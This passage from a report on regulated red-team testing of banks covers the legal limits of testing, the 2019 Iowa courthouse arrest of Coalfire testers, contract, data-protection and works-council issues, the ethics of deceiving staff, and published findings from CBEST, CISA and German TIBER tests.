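Testers who leave the agreed scope lose the protection of the bank's permission. Suppose they find a connection from Veldhuis's payments server to a card company's network and follow it. If they believe the network belongs to Veldhuis, they probably haven't committed the British offence, which requires them to know that the access is unauthorised. The card company might still sue them. Once they see whose network it is, they have to stop and tell the control team, because they then know that their access is unauthorised.

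### The Dallas County courthouse

Testers who enter buildings carry a signed letter from the client, which they call a "get out of jail free" letter. In September 2019, two testers in Iowa went to jail despite carrying one.

The Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, had hired Coalfire, a Colorado security company, to test its computers and buildings. The fullest account is *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment*, by the testers, DeMercurio and Wynn (2026). They wrote it for their later lawsuit, so it is one-sided, but much of it relies on police video. Their contract allowed them to pick locks and enter several buildings, including the Dallas County Courthouse in Adel. The Judicial Branch specifically asked that local police not be told.

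The earlier tests went well. In *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), the testers recall that a state trooper came across them in the Judicial Branch's building, checked their authorisation and let them continue. Their contact congratulated them the next morning, after finding their business card on his desk.

They reached the courthouse in Adel late on 10 September and found a door unlocked. Goodin (2019), a journalist who interviewed the sheriff, writes that they closed the door so that it locked, then slipped a plastic cutting board through the gap and worked the latch open. An alarm went off, and they stayed inside to wait for the police. The sheriff told Goodin that the men were crouching behind a balcony on the anniversary of the 11 September attacks, and that their backpacks made him think of bombs.

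At 12:41 a.m. the testers came downstairs with their hands raised and gave a deputy their letter. A sergeant called Andrew Shirley, one of the three court officials who had signed it, and Shirley confirmed that the test was authorised. At 12:54 a deputy told the testers they could go, but they stayed to answer questions and talk about their work.

Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived two minutes later. He told the testers that the building was "the County's property" and not the court's. He had been speaking to them for less than 45 seconds when he asked a town police officer to take them into custody. The officer didn't want to, and the sheriff's deputies arrested them at 1:04.

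DeMercurio and Wynn spent about 20 hours in jail, accused of burglary and possessing burglar's tools. They say they faced up to seven years in prison. A magistrate raised their bond from $5,000 to $50,000 each. She later said she had not known the courts had hired them, and that if she had, she would have considered releasing them without bond.

Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass in October and dropped the case in January 2020. Business Record's *Dallas County drops charges against pentesting employees testing courthouse security* reports that a trial had been expected that April. The testers then sued the county and the sheriff. Their lawyer, Diaz (2026), announced in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* that the two sides had settled for $600,000 on 21 January 2026. He also criticised the Judicial Branch for distancing itself from the testers after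 the arrest. The testers couldn't hold the branch to account in court because Iowa's legislature had given it immunity.

### Who controlled the courthouse?

*All Charges Dropped in Dallas County Courthouse Security Breach*, by GRL Law, the firm that defended the testers, describes the central dispute as whether the Judicial Branch was entitled to authorise the break-in. No court decided this, because the prosecutors dropped one case and the parties settled the other.

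Both the county and the Judicial Branch had a case. The county provided the building, which also housed its own offices, and the sheriff ran its security. He described the Judicial Branch as a "rent-free tenant". But the courts also had a say in security. A judge had signed the building's security order in 2008, which the sheriff had to carry out, and in 2017 the Iowa Supreme Court banned weapons from the courtrooms and public areas of every courthouse in the state. The Judicial Branch therefore had a reasonable claim to authorise a test of the courtrooms, but a weaker one to authorise a break-in through a door it shared with the county.

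The contract made matters worse because it was unclear about when testing was allowed. One clause limited testing to between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. Mountain Time, although Iowa is in the Central time zone, while another allowed physical tests "during the day and evening". In their court filing, the testers read the hours as 6 p.m. to 6 a.m. According to Krebs on Security's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020), the contract also barred them from forcing doors open or subverting alarms. The sheriff argued that opening a latch with a piece of plastic counted as forcing a door, though the contract expressly allowed lock-picking. He also accused the testers of tampering with the alarm, which Coalfire denied. The sheriff could point to no evidence of tampering when the testers' lawyer later questioned him under oath.

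The sergeant could confirm by telephone that Shirley had authorised the test, but not that Shirley was entitled to authorise it. Checking an official's signature is not enough when others control the premises being tested. The Judicial Branch should have obtained the county's written agreement as well.

It could have done this without spoiling the test. The sheriff could have joined the control team and kept the test secret from the deputies who would answer the alarm. If the Judicial Branch wanted to test the sheriff too, it could have asked the county's elected board to sign and to provide a phone number he could call at one in the morning.

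### What the EU Act requires of testers

European testers have the advantage that a public authority has approved their test plan, but they still need the owners' permission. The Digital Operational Resilience Act gives them no immunity from criminal law. In the United States, by contrast, Congress has given CISA the power to test federal agencies without their permission.

When the authority decides which firms to test under Article 26, the European Commission requires it to consider their size, how easily other firms could replace their services, and how well they can already detect and respond to attacks.

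Under Article 27, the testers who carry out the attack must be highly suitable and reputable, with proven expertise in threat intelligence, penetration testing and red team testing. They must be certified by an accreditation body in a member state or follow a formal code of conduct or ethical framework. They also need an independent assurance or audit report on how they manage the risks of such tests, and insurance that covers misconduct and negligence.

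Words like "highly suitable" are hard to check, so the Commission adds numbers.

| | Outside testers | Threat intelligence provider | Internal testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest team | A manager and two testers | A manager and one other person | A test lead and two others |
| Experience | 5 years for the manager, 2 for each tester | 5 years for the manager, 2 for the other person | At least 12 months employed by the firm or its group's IT provider |
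| Past assignments, as a team | 5 | 3 | No number set |
| References | 5 | 3 | None required |

One company may supply both the intelligence and the attack, but it has to keep the two teams separate. The intelligence staff also can't work for the bank's defenders at the same time.

Before Veldhuis signs a contract, it must show the test manager that its chosen firms meet these requirements, and it may not hire them if the authority disagrees. National security laws can add further conditions. If no suitable firm is available, a bank may in exceptional circumstances hire one that doesn't meet the requirements, provided it reduces and records the resulting risks. The Commission's delegated regulation extends this exception to insurance, but Article 27 of the Act also requires insurance and a delegated regulation can't override the Act, so a bank would be unwise to hire uninsured testers.

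Some firms may use their own staff as testers. The authority must approve this and check that the firm has enough resources and has avoided conflicts of interest. The threat intelligence must still come from outside the firm. Every third test must use outside testers, which for a firm on the usual three-year cycle could mean only once in nine years. Adding one outsider to the firm's own team doesn't meet this requirement, because the Commission counts a mixed team as internal.

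Banks that the ECB classes as significant, such as Veldhuis, may use only outside testers for the compulsory test, however good their own red teams are. Internal testers know the bank better and cost less, but they may hesitate to embarrass colleagues they will work with for years.

### What goes into the contract

The contract turns the bank's general permission into instructions that testers can follow. It should name the people who may attack, the dates, the systems and the methods, and explain what to do when a system turns out to belong to someone else. One person should read the whole contract before anyone signs it, because clauses can conflict, as they did in Iowa. Testers will tend to rely on the more permissive clause, even though a sheriff will tend to rely on the stricter one.

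Most such contracts also contain indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses. Veldhuis might promise to pay if a supplier sues the testers for following its instructions. The testers might promise to pay for damage caused by their own negligence, often up to a fixed limit. The insurance makes the testers' promise worth more, since a company with a few dozen employees could not otherwise cover the losses from a day of missed payments at a large bank. An indemnity can cover a tester's legal fees, but it can't prevent an arrest or a criminal record.

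The contract must also keep the results confidential. Under Article 27, it must ensure that nothing the testers do with the results, from drafting them to destroying them, creates a risk for the bank. The Commission requires the testers to tell the bank which accounts they compromised.

Deleting everything can leave the testers unable to defend themselves against a later claim. If the payments server fails four months after the test, Veldhuis may blame them, and their log might be the only evidence that they never touched the part that failed. The contract could let the bank keep a sealed copy of the log until the time for legal claims has passed.

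### Suppliers who share their machines

Large cloud companies generally let customers test the software they run on rented machines. They forbid attacks on the shared equipment underneath, because these could affect thousands of other customers. This permission is enough for many tests, but not if threat intelligence suggests that an attacker would go through the cloud company itself.

Under the Act, a contract for computer services that support a critical or important function must oblige the supplier to take part in the bank's threat-led tests and cooperate fully. If Veldhuis signed its cloud contract years ago without such a clause, it has to renegotiate before it can test those systems. It would be wise to do so long before it receives a notification, because a sudden request for permission to attack could reveal the test.

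If a supplier reasonably objects that a test for one bank could disturb its other customers or expose their data, the Act allows a pooled test. The supplier hires the outside testers itself, and several financial firms take part under the direction of one of them. The European Commission requires at least one scenario to include the supplier's underlying systems, and each firm's control team still makes its own risk assessment. Pooling replaces several attacks on the same supplier with one, but more people at more firms have to keep the test secret.

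Employees' private devices are harder to deal with because the bank's permission doesn't cover them. If a clerk opens the testers' email on her own phone, a scope limit in the testers' implant protects her and also protects the testers legally.

### Customers and employees whose data the testers see

The flag contains Veldhuis's planted records instead of real customer data, but the testers may still see real names and balances on the way to it. As soon as they do, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies, and it requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. Consent is one of several possible bases, but asking customers for it would be impractical, and asking employees would reveal the test.

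To justify using personal data in a compulsory test, the bank can rely on its legal obligation to carry out the test. In a voluntary test, it would normally rely on its legitimate interest in secure systems, which the GDPR's recitals recognise, and weigh this against the interests of the people whose data is used. In both cases, the bank may use only the data it needs. For example, if copying ten invented records is enough to prove that a tester reached the customer database, she has no reason to copy real ones.

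The testers usually handle this data on the bank's behalf, so the GDPR requires a written contract that limits them to the bank's instructions. If a thief steals a tester's laptop with customer records on it, the bank may have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours, even though the test was authorised. It may also have to notify the customers if the risk to them is high.

Threat intelligence providers also research employees, since an attacker would. The Commission's description of the attack includes analysing information about the firm's "infrastructure, facilities, and employees". Information about an employee is personal data even if it is public, and the provider needs a reason to collect it. A payments clerk's job title on a networking site is clearly relevant, because criminals could use it to choose whom to deceive. Knowing where her children go to school might help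 a blackmailer, but the testers may not blackmail her, so it is hard to see why the provider should record it. The law protects information about health, politics or union membership more strictly.

People normally have a right to know that someone is collecting data about them. The GDPR makes an exception when the data comes from a source other than the person and telling them would seriously impair the purpose of collecting it, as it would in a secret test. The bank must still protect people's interests, for example by leaving names out of the final report.

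### Works councils

In some countries, employees' elected representatives also have a say. German employers, for example, need the agreement of the elected works council before they use technical equipment to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The courts apply this to any equipment capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so a tool that records which clerk clicked on a forged email would probably count.

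A 2000 decision by Germany's Federal Labour Court suggests a way to limit the problem. A bank had hired an outside company to send test customers to its counters without telling the staff. The court held that the works council had no right to a say, because the bank couldn't connect the results with individual employees or groups of them. An unannounced security test could follow the same principle if the testers keep employees' names from the bank. This is difficult in a small security team, where everyone knows who was on duty during the test.

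In the Netherlands, the works council must consent to company rules on employees' personal data and on systems that can monitor employees. A single test may not count as such a rule, but a standing policy on secret tests probably does.

Both countries allow employers to bind works council members to secrecy, so Veldhuis could in principle consult a few of them before each test. But the test manager would have to approve each person it told, and a council member might work in the security operations centre. It would be simpler to reach a general agreement years in advance that covers all future security tests and forbids managers from disciplining anyone over the results. Veldhuis's analysts would then know that the bank sometimes runs secret tests, but not that one had begun.

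## Whether it is right to deceive the defenders

The bank's board had agreed to the unannounced test, but nobody had asked Veldhuis's analyst, who thought she was stopping criminals when she disconnected two machines in week 9. Suppose she worked through the night and missed her daughter's birthday, and the head of security thanked her in the morning. Within a month she learns that the criminals were contractors, that he had known all along, and that a report will list the alerts she missed.

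The consent of a bank's board makes a test attack lawful, but it doesn't settle whether the bank treats its defenders fairly by deceiving them. The same question applies to people outside the security team, such as an employee who opens the testers' forged email or a helpdesk clerk who resets a password for a stranger.

### Why the bank might be justified

If Veldhuis's defences fail, much of the harm falls on people who had no say in them, such as customers who then can't pay their rent. They can't inspect the bank's security themselves, so they have a strong interest in someone else doing it. People also behave differently when they know about a test, so no truthful method measures how they behave when they don't know.

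During the test, analysts do their normal work. The bank pays them to investigate intruders, and a false alarm at 2 a.m. is part of the job. An Aristotelian philosopher might go further and argue that members of a community have a duty to help keep it safe. On this view, the bank doesn't strictly need the analysts' consent, but it must use moderate methods and limit the harm.

This argument is weaker for a receptionist, who took a job helping visitors, not fighting criminals. It also depends on Veldhuis fixing what the testers find, because otherwise the bank has deceived its staff without helping its customers.

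### What the staff could object to

The most basic objection is that a lie takes away a person's choice. In *Necessity for Ethics in Social Engineering Research*, Mouton, Malan and colleagues (2015) examine social engineering, or manipulating people to get into a system, under three moral theories. They conclude that testing people's awareness with tricks is acceptable under utilitarianism, which judges an act by its consequences. Under virtue ethics, which judges an act by the character it shows, it is acceptable if the researchers debrief everyone properly. It is unacceptable under deontology, which judges an act by whether it follows moral rules, because people have not consented to the lie.

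Anyone who accepts that rule without exceptions has to reject every unannounced test that the staff haven't agreed to, as well as the New York hospital drills, in which actors lied to nurses about their symptoms. Most people probably think some deception of this kind is acceptable if it protects others and does little harm, so whether a test is acceptable depends on its details.

Another objection is that deception damages trust. Faily, McAlaney and Iacob, in *Ethical Dilemmas and Dimensions in Penetration Testing*, interviewed eight professional testers, who generally accepted that deceiving staff could break the trust between them and their company. Some thought a company's security policy justified the deception. Others said they or their firms avoided social engineering because it could hurt the people they deceived and the testers' own careers. Some still accepted it as part of a red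 team test.

The control team can limit the damage by withholding information where possible instead of lying. A head of security who refuses a shutdown because he "accepts the risk" is hiding the test, but what he says is true. If he tells the analysts that they have found a small local penetration test, he misleads them, and they will have reason to doubt him the next time he reassures them.

Staff may also fear blame. Mouton and colleagues describe a guard who patrols a building as instructed. A tester times the patrol and picks a lock on whichever side the guard has just left. Punishing the guard would be wrong under all three theories, because he did his job and the fault lies in the patrol plan.

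The ECB's rule that nobody passes or fails a TIBER-EU test protects the bank more than its analysts. A manager may still remember an analyst's missed alert when deciding on promotions, so the bank needs its own rule that test results won't affect anyone's pay or job.

Researchers disagree about whether testers should name the people they fooled. Mouton and colleagues accept naming them under all three theories, partly because they expect the tester to advise managers to train these people rather than punish them. *Refining the POINTER "Human Firewall" Pentesting Framework* (Archibald and Renaud, 2019) leaves the names out. That seems safer for a clerk who clicked on a link, since the tester can't control what a manager later does with her name. It would protect an analyst in a small security team less, because the analyst would be easy to identify anyway.

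### The standards for research on people

The American Psychological Association's ethics code, which Open Textbooks for Hong Kong reprints, allows psychologists to deceive research participants only if the study's value justifies it and no effective truthful method is feasible. Researchers may not deceive people about anything likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as feasible and let participants withdraw their data. An ethics committee usually reviews such studies beforehand.

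Committees sometimes approve deception without any consent. *Do black lives matter to employers?* describes a study of hiring discrimination that a University of Oxford committee approved even though the employers didn't know they were taking part. The researchers argued that no truthful design could measure discrimination as well, that the subject mattered to society and that employers would suffer minimal harm.

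These standards don't normally bind a bank, because it is testing its own security and not trying to produce general knowledge. They are still useful for judging an ordinary test, and they could become binding if researchers used the test to study an AI attacker.

| Standard | What TIBER-EU provides | Does it meet the standard? |
|---|---|---|
| No truthful alternative | Secrecy, because a warned team behaves differently | Yes for the test as a whole, but not for every lie in it |
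| Minimal risk to people | Bans on threats, bribes and blackmail | Partly |
| Debriefing | An explanation after the attack, and a replay | For the main defenders, but late |
| Independent review | A test manager who approves the attack plan | Partly, as there is no ethics board |
| Right to withdraw | Nothing | No |

The risk to people gets less attention than the risk to computers. The ECB's list of risks for the control team to consider doesn't include exhausting or frightening staff. A control team could add these risks and, for instance, agree to pause the attack if the same analyst has worked two nights in a row.

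TIBER-EU does best at debriefing. According to *Honesty in Human Subject Research*, debriefing should remove false beliefs, relieve distress, hold researchers accountable for the deception and let people withdraw their data. The replay should remove false beliefs thoroughly. Defenders also attend the feedback meeting at the end, where they can criticise how the bank and the testers treated them. Neither meeting is designed to relieve distress, though a good manager could talk to the analyst privately.

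But the explanation can come late or never. An employee whom the testers fool in week 2 has to wait at least ten weeks for it. The ECB wants only "relevant and appropriate" defenders at the replay, so a payments clerk who opened a forged email may not be invited. *Informing, simulating experience, or both* describes a phishing experiment at a Dutch ministry in which the researchers explained everything to all the participants the day after the last fake email. A bank can't do that during a secret test, but once the attack is over, it could speak to everyone the testers deceived.

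Even a prompt debriefing can't undo a deception. *Honesty in Human Subject Research* argues that people can't consent to a lie retrospectively. An analyst who says afterwards that she doesn't mind has forgiven the bank, but she never gave it permission.

The missing right to withdraw is harder to fix. *To Intervene or Not to Intervene* describes an experiment in which volunteers thought they were assessing a venue for parties, while actors among them portrayed warning signs of sexual assault. It says that participants in such research must be free to leave at any point, including after they learn the truth. Veldhuis's analyst can't leave a test she doesn't know about. She can't fully withdraw her data either, because the bank needs to know that someone closed an important alert in week 3. The bank could at least let her remove her name and other personal details from the reports.

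The test manager provides some independent review, but mainly checks that the test is safe and follows the framework. Nobody is specifically assigned to represent the staff. Veldhuis could add one person from outside the security department to the control team, sworn to secrecy, to read the parts of the attack plan that involve deceiving people.

### Agreeing to be deceived

Staff could also agree in advance that secret tests may happen at any time. Medical researchers have a similar practice called authorised deception, described in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*. Before people volunteer, researchers tell them that some of the information they receive will be misleading, but not which part. People can then decide whether to take part on those terms.

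*Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* raises several doubts about telling participants that they will be deceived without telling them how. Participants may try to guess the lie, which could distort the results, and knowing that someone is deceiving them could make them anxious. They might also object to the particular deception if they knew what it was.

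Guessing should be less of a problem at a bank, because the agreement would cover years instead of one afternoon. If Veldhuis has one 12-week attack every three years, a test is under way about 8% of the time. Analysts at large European banks can already learn from the law that their employer must run these tests, so a general notice would reveal little.

A greater danger is that analysts will mistake a real attack for a test. Suppose serious intruders get into Veldhuis once every 12 years on average, and testers once every 3 years. Four out of five convincing intrusions would then be tests, and an analyst who knew this might be tempted to ignore an alert. The bank therefore has to pair the notice with a firm rule that staff treat every intrusion as real until someone with authority tells them otherwise.

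Employees may also have little freedom to refuse. An analyst who needs her salary will probably sign whatever is in her contract. She could have a real choice if the bank let her move to other work without penalty, but the bank would learn little from the test if its best analysts opted out. For many employees, then, the agreement would be closer to fair notice than to consent. Notice is still useful, because employees who know their employer runs secret tests are less likely to feel betrayed by one.

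The agreement should also set limits on the deception. An analyst who agrees to let testers pose as criminals on the network hasn't agreed to let them phone her at home and pretend to be from her son's school.

### How far testers may go in tricking people

The ECB lets testers use what they have learned about employees to deceive them by email, by telephone or in person, and lets them send people into the bank under a false identity. It bans bribes, threats and blackmail. Within that limit, it leaves the testers, the control team and the test manager to set the ethical boundaries for social engineering. The attack plan must list these boundaries, the permitted and forbidden techniques, and the measures to protect people's privacy.

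Mouton and colleagues give an example that shows why the ban on bribes is sensible. A tester offers a badly paid employee far more than his salary in return for information. They judge this acceptable under utilitarianism, because the employee can later warn his colleagues, but wrong under the other two theories. The utilitarian case looks weak, since the bank could warn everyone about bribery without tempting someone who needs the money, and most people would learn little from hearing that a badly paid employee accepted a large sum.

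They also describe a receptionist who lets a waiting visitor plug his laptop into the company's network, because her instructions are to help customers and no rule forbids it. All three theories allow the tester to report this as a successful attack, since the report should lead the company to correct its rules. The tester should state in the report that she followed her instructions, because readers who see only "reception failed" will blame her for a gap that her managers left.

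Archibald and Renaud are much stricter than the ECB. Their 17 ethical principles, drawn from earlier work, include letting employees opt out, debriefing them and avoiding unnecessary deception. They would forbid testers to use personal information to target an employee without her permission, although criminals routinely do this. A week before the test, the employer tells staff that an ethical hacker will visit, but not that the hacker will be testing people. This warning may suit the small businesses they were writing for, but it would undermine a TIBER-EU test.

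Their advice on fake emails shows how hard such limits are to keep. They say a fake email shouldn't look too much like one from a colleague, because staff may see it as entrapment, yet several emails in their framework appear to come from the owner of the business.

### The GoDaddy bonus

In December 2020, GoDaddy, an American company that registers internet addresses, sent employees an email that falsely promised a $650 holiday bonus if they filled in a form with some personal details. About 500 people fell for it. Two days later, the company told them they had failed a phishing test and would have to repeat their security training. After The Copper Courier, an Arizona news site, reported the story, GoDaddy apologised and said it needed to be more sensitive to its employees.

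The control team can replace a cruel email with a leg-up, giving the testers access to a laptop as if its owner had fallen for it. The company could fairly reply that criminals use exactly this kind of lure, but the testers at Veldhuis don't do everything that criminals do. They got a clerk's login as a leg-up instead of bribing her.

The bonus email also did harm that a debriefing couldn't repair. Anyone who had already planned how to spend $650 during the pandemic felt the loss when the explanation came, whereas an employee who learns that a parcel notice was fake has lost nothing. Because the email posed as a gift from the company, employees also had reason to doubt the company's next announcement. In its *Social Engineering Code of Ethics*, Social-Engineer, a company that sells such tests, tells testers to "leave others feeling better for having met you", a standard that few tests will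 meet and that a fake bonus was never likely to.

### What simulated phishing achieves

Companies usually justify fake phishing emails as training, so the deception is easier to defend if the training works. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, a Californian medical centre. The centre randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups and sent them one fake email a month for eight months between January and October 2023. In four groups, anyone who clicked on the link saw a training page, with a different kind of page for each group. In the control group, they saw only an error message.

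Trained employees were only 1.7 percentage points less likely to click than the control group. The choice of email mattered far more, since 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password and 30.8% on one about a change to the vacation policy. Employees completed only 24% of the training sessions, and more than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds. People who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click later than those who didn't finish, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

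Other field studies are no more encouraging. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), by Lain and colleagues, followed about 14,000 employees of a company for 15 months and showed half of them a training page when they failed a test. In the group with training, 801 employees clicked on at least two emails, compared with 647 in the group without. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), by Lain and Jost, found that training did help, but by reminding employees of the threat, since they rarely read the content. An honest reminder might therefore help as much as a deceptive test. The study doesn't settle this, because the reminders it compared with training warned of consequences for failing later tests.

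The San Diego trial also illustrates the ethical problems. Employees knew that the medical centre sent fake emails, but not when, and it assured them that the results wouldn't affect their jobs. People in the control group who clicked received no explanation, so some may still not know they were deceived. The university's review board decided that the study wasn't research on human subjects, because the data already existed and was anonymous. By contrast, *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention* reports a phishing simulation at a Norwegian hospital in which the researchers got an ethics committee's clearance, debriefed participants and sought their consent.

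These results weaken the case for routine fake phishing, but they matter less for a threat-led test, in which the email is only a way in and the bank mainly wants to know what happens next. They do suggest that the testers could often skip the email. In the San Diego trial, 56% of employees clicked at least once in eight months, so falling for a fake email is normal and no reason to blame anyone. If each recipient has an independent 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one of 20 does so is:

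1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

Veldhuis can assume that someone will click on a phishing email, so it doesn't need to deceive employees to find out. It has a better reason to send one if it wants to know whether employees report it and how quickly the analysts react. A dull message about a shared document would test this as well as one promising a fake bonus.

### Testing people whose organisation hasn't agreed

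In all these tests, the employer at least had agreed. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, two researchers at the University of Minnesota, used false names to send small changes, without any such agreement, to the maintainers of Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet. Each change appeared to fix a minor fault but was meant to make a security flaw possible. The researchers called these changes "hypocrite commits" (a commit is a recorded change to a program's code). They wanted to see whether the maintainers would notice, and said they would reveal each flaw before it could enter the code.

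The maintainers rejected or ignored the harmful changes. But in April 2021 another member of the same research group sent in more faulty changes, and Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, banned the whole university from contributing. Developers then spent weeks rechecking hundreds of its earlier changes. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

Wu and Lu could defend their deception in much the same way as a bank, since millions of people depend on Linux and a warning would have spoiled the experiment. However, nobody responsible for Linux had weighed the benefits against the maintainers' time, and nobody on the maintainers' side could stop the test or confirm that the flaws were harmless. A few senior maintainers could have done this while keeping the test secret, as a control team does. The university's review board didn't fill this role, because the researchers approached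 it only after the experiment, and it decided that they hadn't done research on people.

A bank could make this mistake on a smaller scale with its suppliers. If only the bank has agreed to the test, a supplier's engineer who spends the night chasing the testers is in much the same position as the Linux maintainers. Veldhuis should therefore get the supplier's agreement even where its contract doesn't require it, and ask the supplier to promise its staff that nobody will suffer for the results.

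## What the tests have found and how far to trust it

There is little public evidence on whether secret tests find serious weaknesses, or whether firms then repair them, because authorities keep each firm's results confidential. The most regular public account is the British regulators' yearly summary of CBEST findings.

### The 2025 CBEST review

The Bank of England (2025) based its latest review on 13 assessments of banks, insurers, asset managers and the firms that run payment and trading systems. Most of the weaknesses it describes are ordinary. Some firms allowed weak passwords, and some employees kept passwords in spreadsheets or open shared folders. Other firms gave accounts more access than they needed, so testers who took over one account could then take over more powerful ones. Testers also exploited computers that lacked security updates, and networks with too little separation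 between software development systems and live ones.

Detection was often weak too. Some firms had tuned their monitoring poorly, so they missed the early stages of the attack or didn't notice data leaving the network. At some firms the helpdesk did little or nothing to check who was calling. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which contributed to the review, says the criminal group Scattered Spider exploits this weakness by persuading helpdesk staff to reset passwords.

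The findings depend partly on which attacks the testers tried. The most common scenarios in 2025 involved a compromised supplier, a deceived employee or a malicious insider, so the review provides less evidence about weaknesses that only other kinds of attack would expose.

### What the figure of 469 means

The Bank of England also counted 469 "successful tactics" in the 2025 assessments, or about 36 per assessment. It classified them with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. ATT&CK defines a tactic as a goal, such as stealing passwords, and a technique as a way of achieving it. It then listed only 14 tactics for attacks on company networks, so the 13 tests could have produced at most 182 if each tactic counted once per test. The Bank must have counted something smaller, probably individual techniques or repeated uses of them.

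The figure isn't a success rate, because the Bank doesn't publish the number of failed attempts:

success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

The review is compatible with a success rate of 78% if the testers made 600 attempts, or 9% if they made 5,000.

Even the true rate would be hard to interpret. A tester who guesses a password on the fortieth try could record 40 attempts or one. A technique can also work but set off an alarm that ends the attack an hour later. And some successes are weak evidence about a firm's defences. For example, the review's list of techniques includes collecting employees' names and job titles from public sources, which no bank can entirely prevent. A more useful figure would be how often the testers reached their target systems before the defenders stopped them, but the review doesn't include it.

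### What persisted from 2024

The Bank of England described many of the same weaknesses in its 2024 review.

| Weakness | 2024 review | 2025 review |
|---|---|---|
| Weak or badly stored passwords | Yes | Yes |
| Accounts with too much access | Yes | Yes |
| Unpatched or badly configured systems | Yes | Yes |
| Poorly separated networks | Yes | Yes |
| Poorly tuned detection | Yes | Yes |
| Staff whom testers could deceive | Yes | Yes |
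| Important logins without a second check of identity | Yes | Only in the advice to firms |
| Failure to contain testers after detecting them | Yes | Not listed |
| Weak encryption of stored data | Not listed | Yes |
| Helpdesks that barely check callers | Not listed | Yes |

The Bank doesn't say how many firms had each weakness, so a weakness could drop off the list because one firm fixed it or because the Bank chose to emphasise something else. The changes between the two reviews therefore don't show that firms learned to contain intruders or that their helpdesks got worse.

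The firms are also anonymous, and each review covers only those that took part in that cycle. The same weaknesses could therefore recur because firms ignored their own results or because different firms had the same problems. The second explanation would reflect less badly on the tested firms, but it would suggest that the reviews aren't doing what regulators publish them to do, which is help firms learn from one another's tests.

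Firms' apparent improvement in threat intelligence between 2024 and 2025 is hard to interpret, because firms assessed themselves in 2025 and the participants may have been different. In 2024, firms scored poorly on the day-to-day work of gathering and using threat intelligence. In 2025, this was their strongest area, and they exceeded their targets in every area.

### Five months in a federal agency

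CISA, the US cyber defence agency, describes individual tests in much more detail. In the unannounced part of its 2023 SILENTSHIELD assessment of a large federal agency, the red team got in through an unpatched web server and, separately, through a phishing email. The team found a file of passwords that a former employee had left on an open shared drive. Two of the accounts the team used had kept the same passwords for more than eight years. The team took control of the agency's whole Windows network and then moved into a partner organisation's network.

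After reaching their main goals, the testers began using a wider and often cruder set of tools to attract attention. One faulty program sent 8 gigabytes of data in an afternoon, and the agency's tools didn't flag it as unusual. When CISA told the security operations centre about the test, five months after it began, the centre didn't appear to be investigating.

CISA concludes that the defenders failed to detect the red team throughout this phase, but it also says in its detailed account that security software had caught several of the testers' tools, including the program in the original phishing email. The defenders' daily routine didn't always include checking those alerts. System administrators spent weeks looking into strange behaviour on the network, and the security operations centre knew nothing about it. The testers saw the administrators searching and reinstalled their software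 somewhere else.

The agency therefore had some of the evidence it needed. Better detection software might have produced more alerts, but someone would still have had to read them and tell the right colleagues. A test that only checked whether the software raised an alert would have missed this problem.

### A test in which the defenders got a hint

CISA's test of a critical infrastructure operator, which lasted about three months, had a more mixed result. The testers sent tailored emails to 13 employees. One employee opened two malicious files, but a security control blocked them and generated an alert, which nobody read.

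The testers then found a web server with a known flaw. Someone had already left a program there for controlling it remotely, probably during earlier authorised security research. CISA considered this so dangerous that it officially notified the operator, and the defenders began looking for intruders. A week later, the defenders declared an incident. Over several weeks, they removed the testers from all but four computers.

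They did this mainly on the operator's Linux machines. The testers had taken control of the Windows network about two weeks after getting in, and the defenders did not detect their activity there. Eventually the testers and the few insiders who knew about the test agreed that the defenders should stop blocking the testers and only report what they saw.

The detections on Linux, like the five later ones at Veldhuis, are poor evidence of what the defenders would have noticed without the notification. But the notification didn't reveal the test, and defenders also receive such warnings before real attacks, so the result is reasonable evidence of how this team responds to a warning.

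CISA then staged 13 conspicuous events to provoke a response. In one, fake ransomware appeared on the screens of nine employees. Two reported it, which was enough for the defenders to find all the affected computers. Five probably just restarted their machines.

In a 2022 test of another large infrastructure organisation, requests for a second proof of identity kept the red team out of one sensitive system (CISA, 2023). The team had a workable plan for reaching a second sensitive system but ran out of time. CISA described the organisation's security programme as mature, but the testers still moved between several of its sites.

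CISA gives no figure for its red teams' overall success rate, but it says they commonly gain access to Active Directory, the system that manages accounts on a Windows network, and rarely meet defenders who can secure and monitor it quickly. CISA also chooses which tests to publish, and a serious security failure makes a more instructive report than an unsuccessful attack, so the published cases may well be worse than average.

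### What is public about TIBER tests

European authorities had carried out over 100 TIBER tests by April 2023, according to the ECB's *More than 100 TIBER tests conducted* (2023). Public accounts of the combined results are scarce and contain almost no figures. Danmarks Nationalbank (2021), Denmark's central bank, refers to "good experiences" with its tests but doesn't quantify them.

The most concrete account is *TIBER-DE* (Sinn, 2022), a set of slides by a member of the team that oversees the tests at Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank. Testers got into accounts in several cases by trying the passwords "Corona21" and "Sommer21" ("Summer21"). They also got into internal systems because a second identity check was missing. Employees left doors open while they smoked and left windows tilted open overnight. Some employees noticed the testers inside the building but let them go, which fits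 Sinn's more general lesson that detecting an attack doesn't necessarily mean stopping it.

Sinn doesn't say how many German tests there were or how many involved each weakness, so "several cases" could mean most of the tests or a small minority.

The authorities have the material for better statistics. Under the ECB's *TIBER test summary report guidance* (2025), each firm's summary includes the captured and missed flags, the blue team's detections and any leg-ups. Under the TIBER-EU text reproduced in *Closure phase*, each national team is also to analyse all its tests for common weaknesses and pass on the findings in a suitable form, which could mean a private briefing for banks. Sharing between firms is voluntary and can be anonymous, according to DNB and Bundesbank's *TIBER Short Read*.

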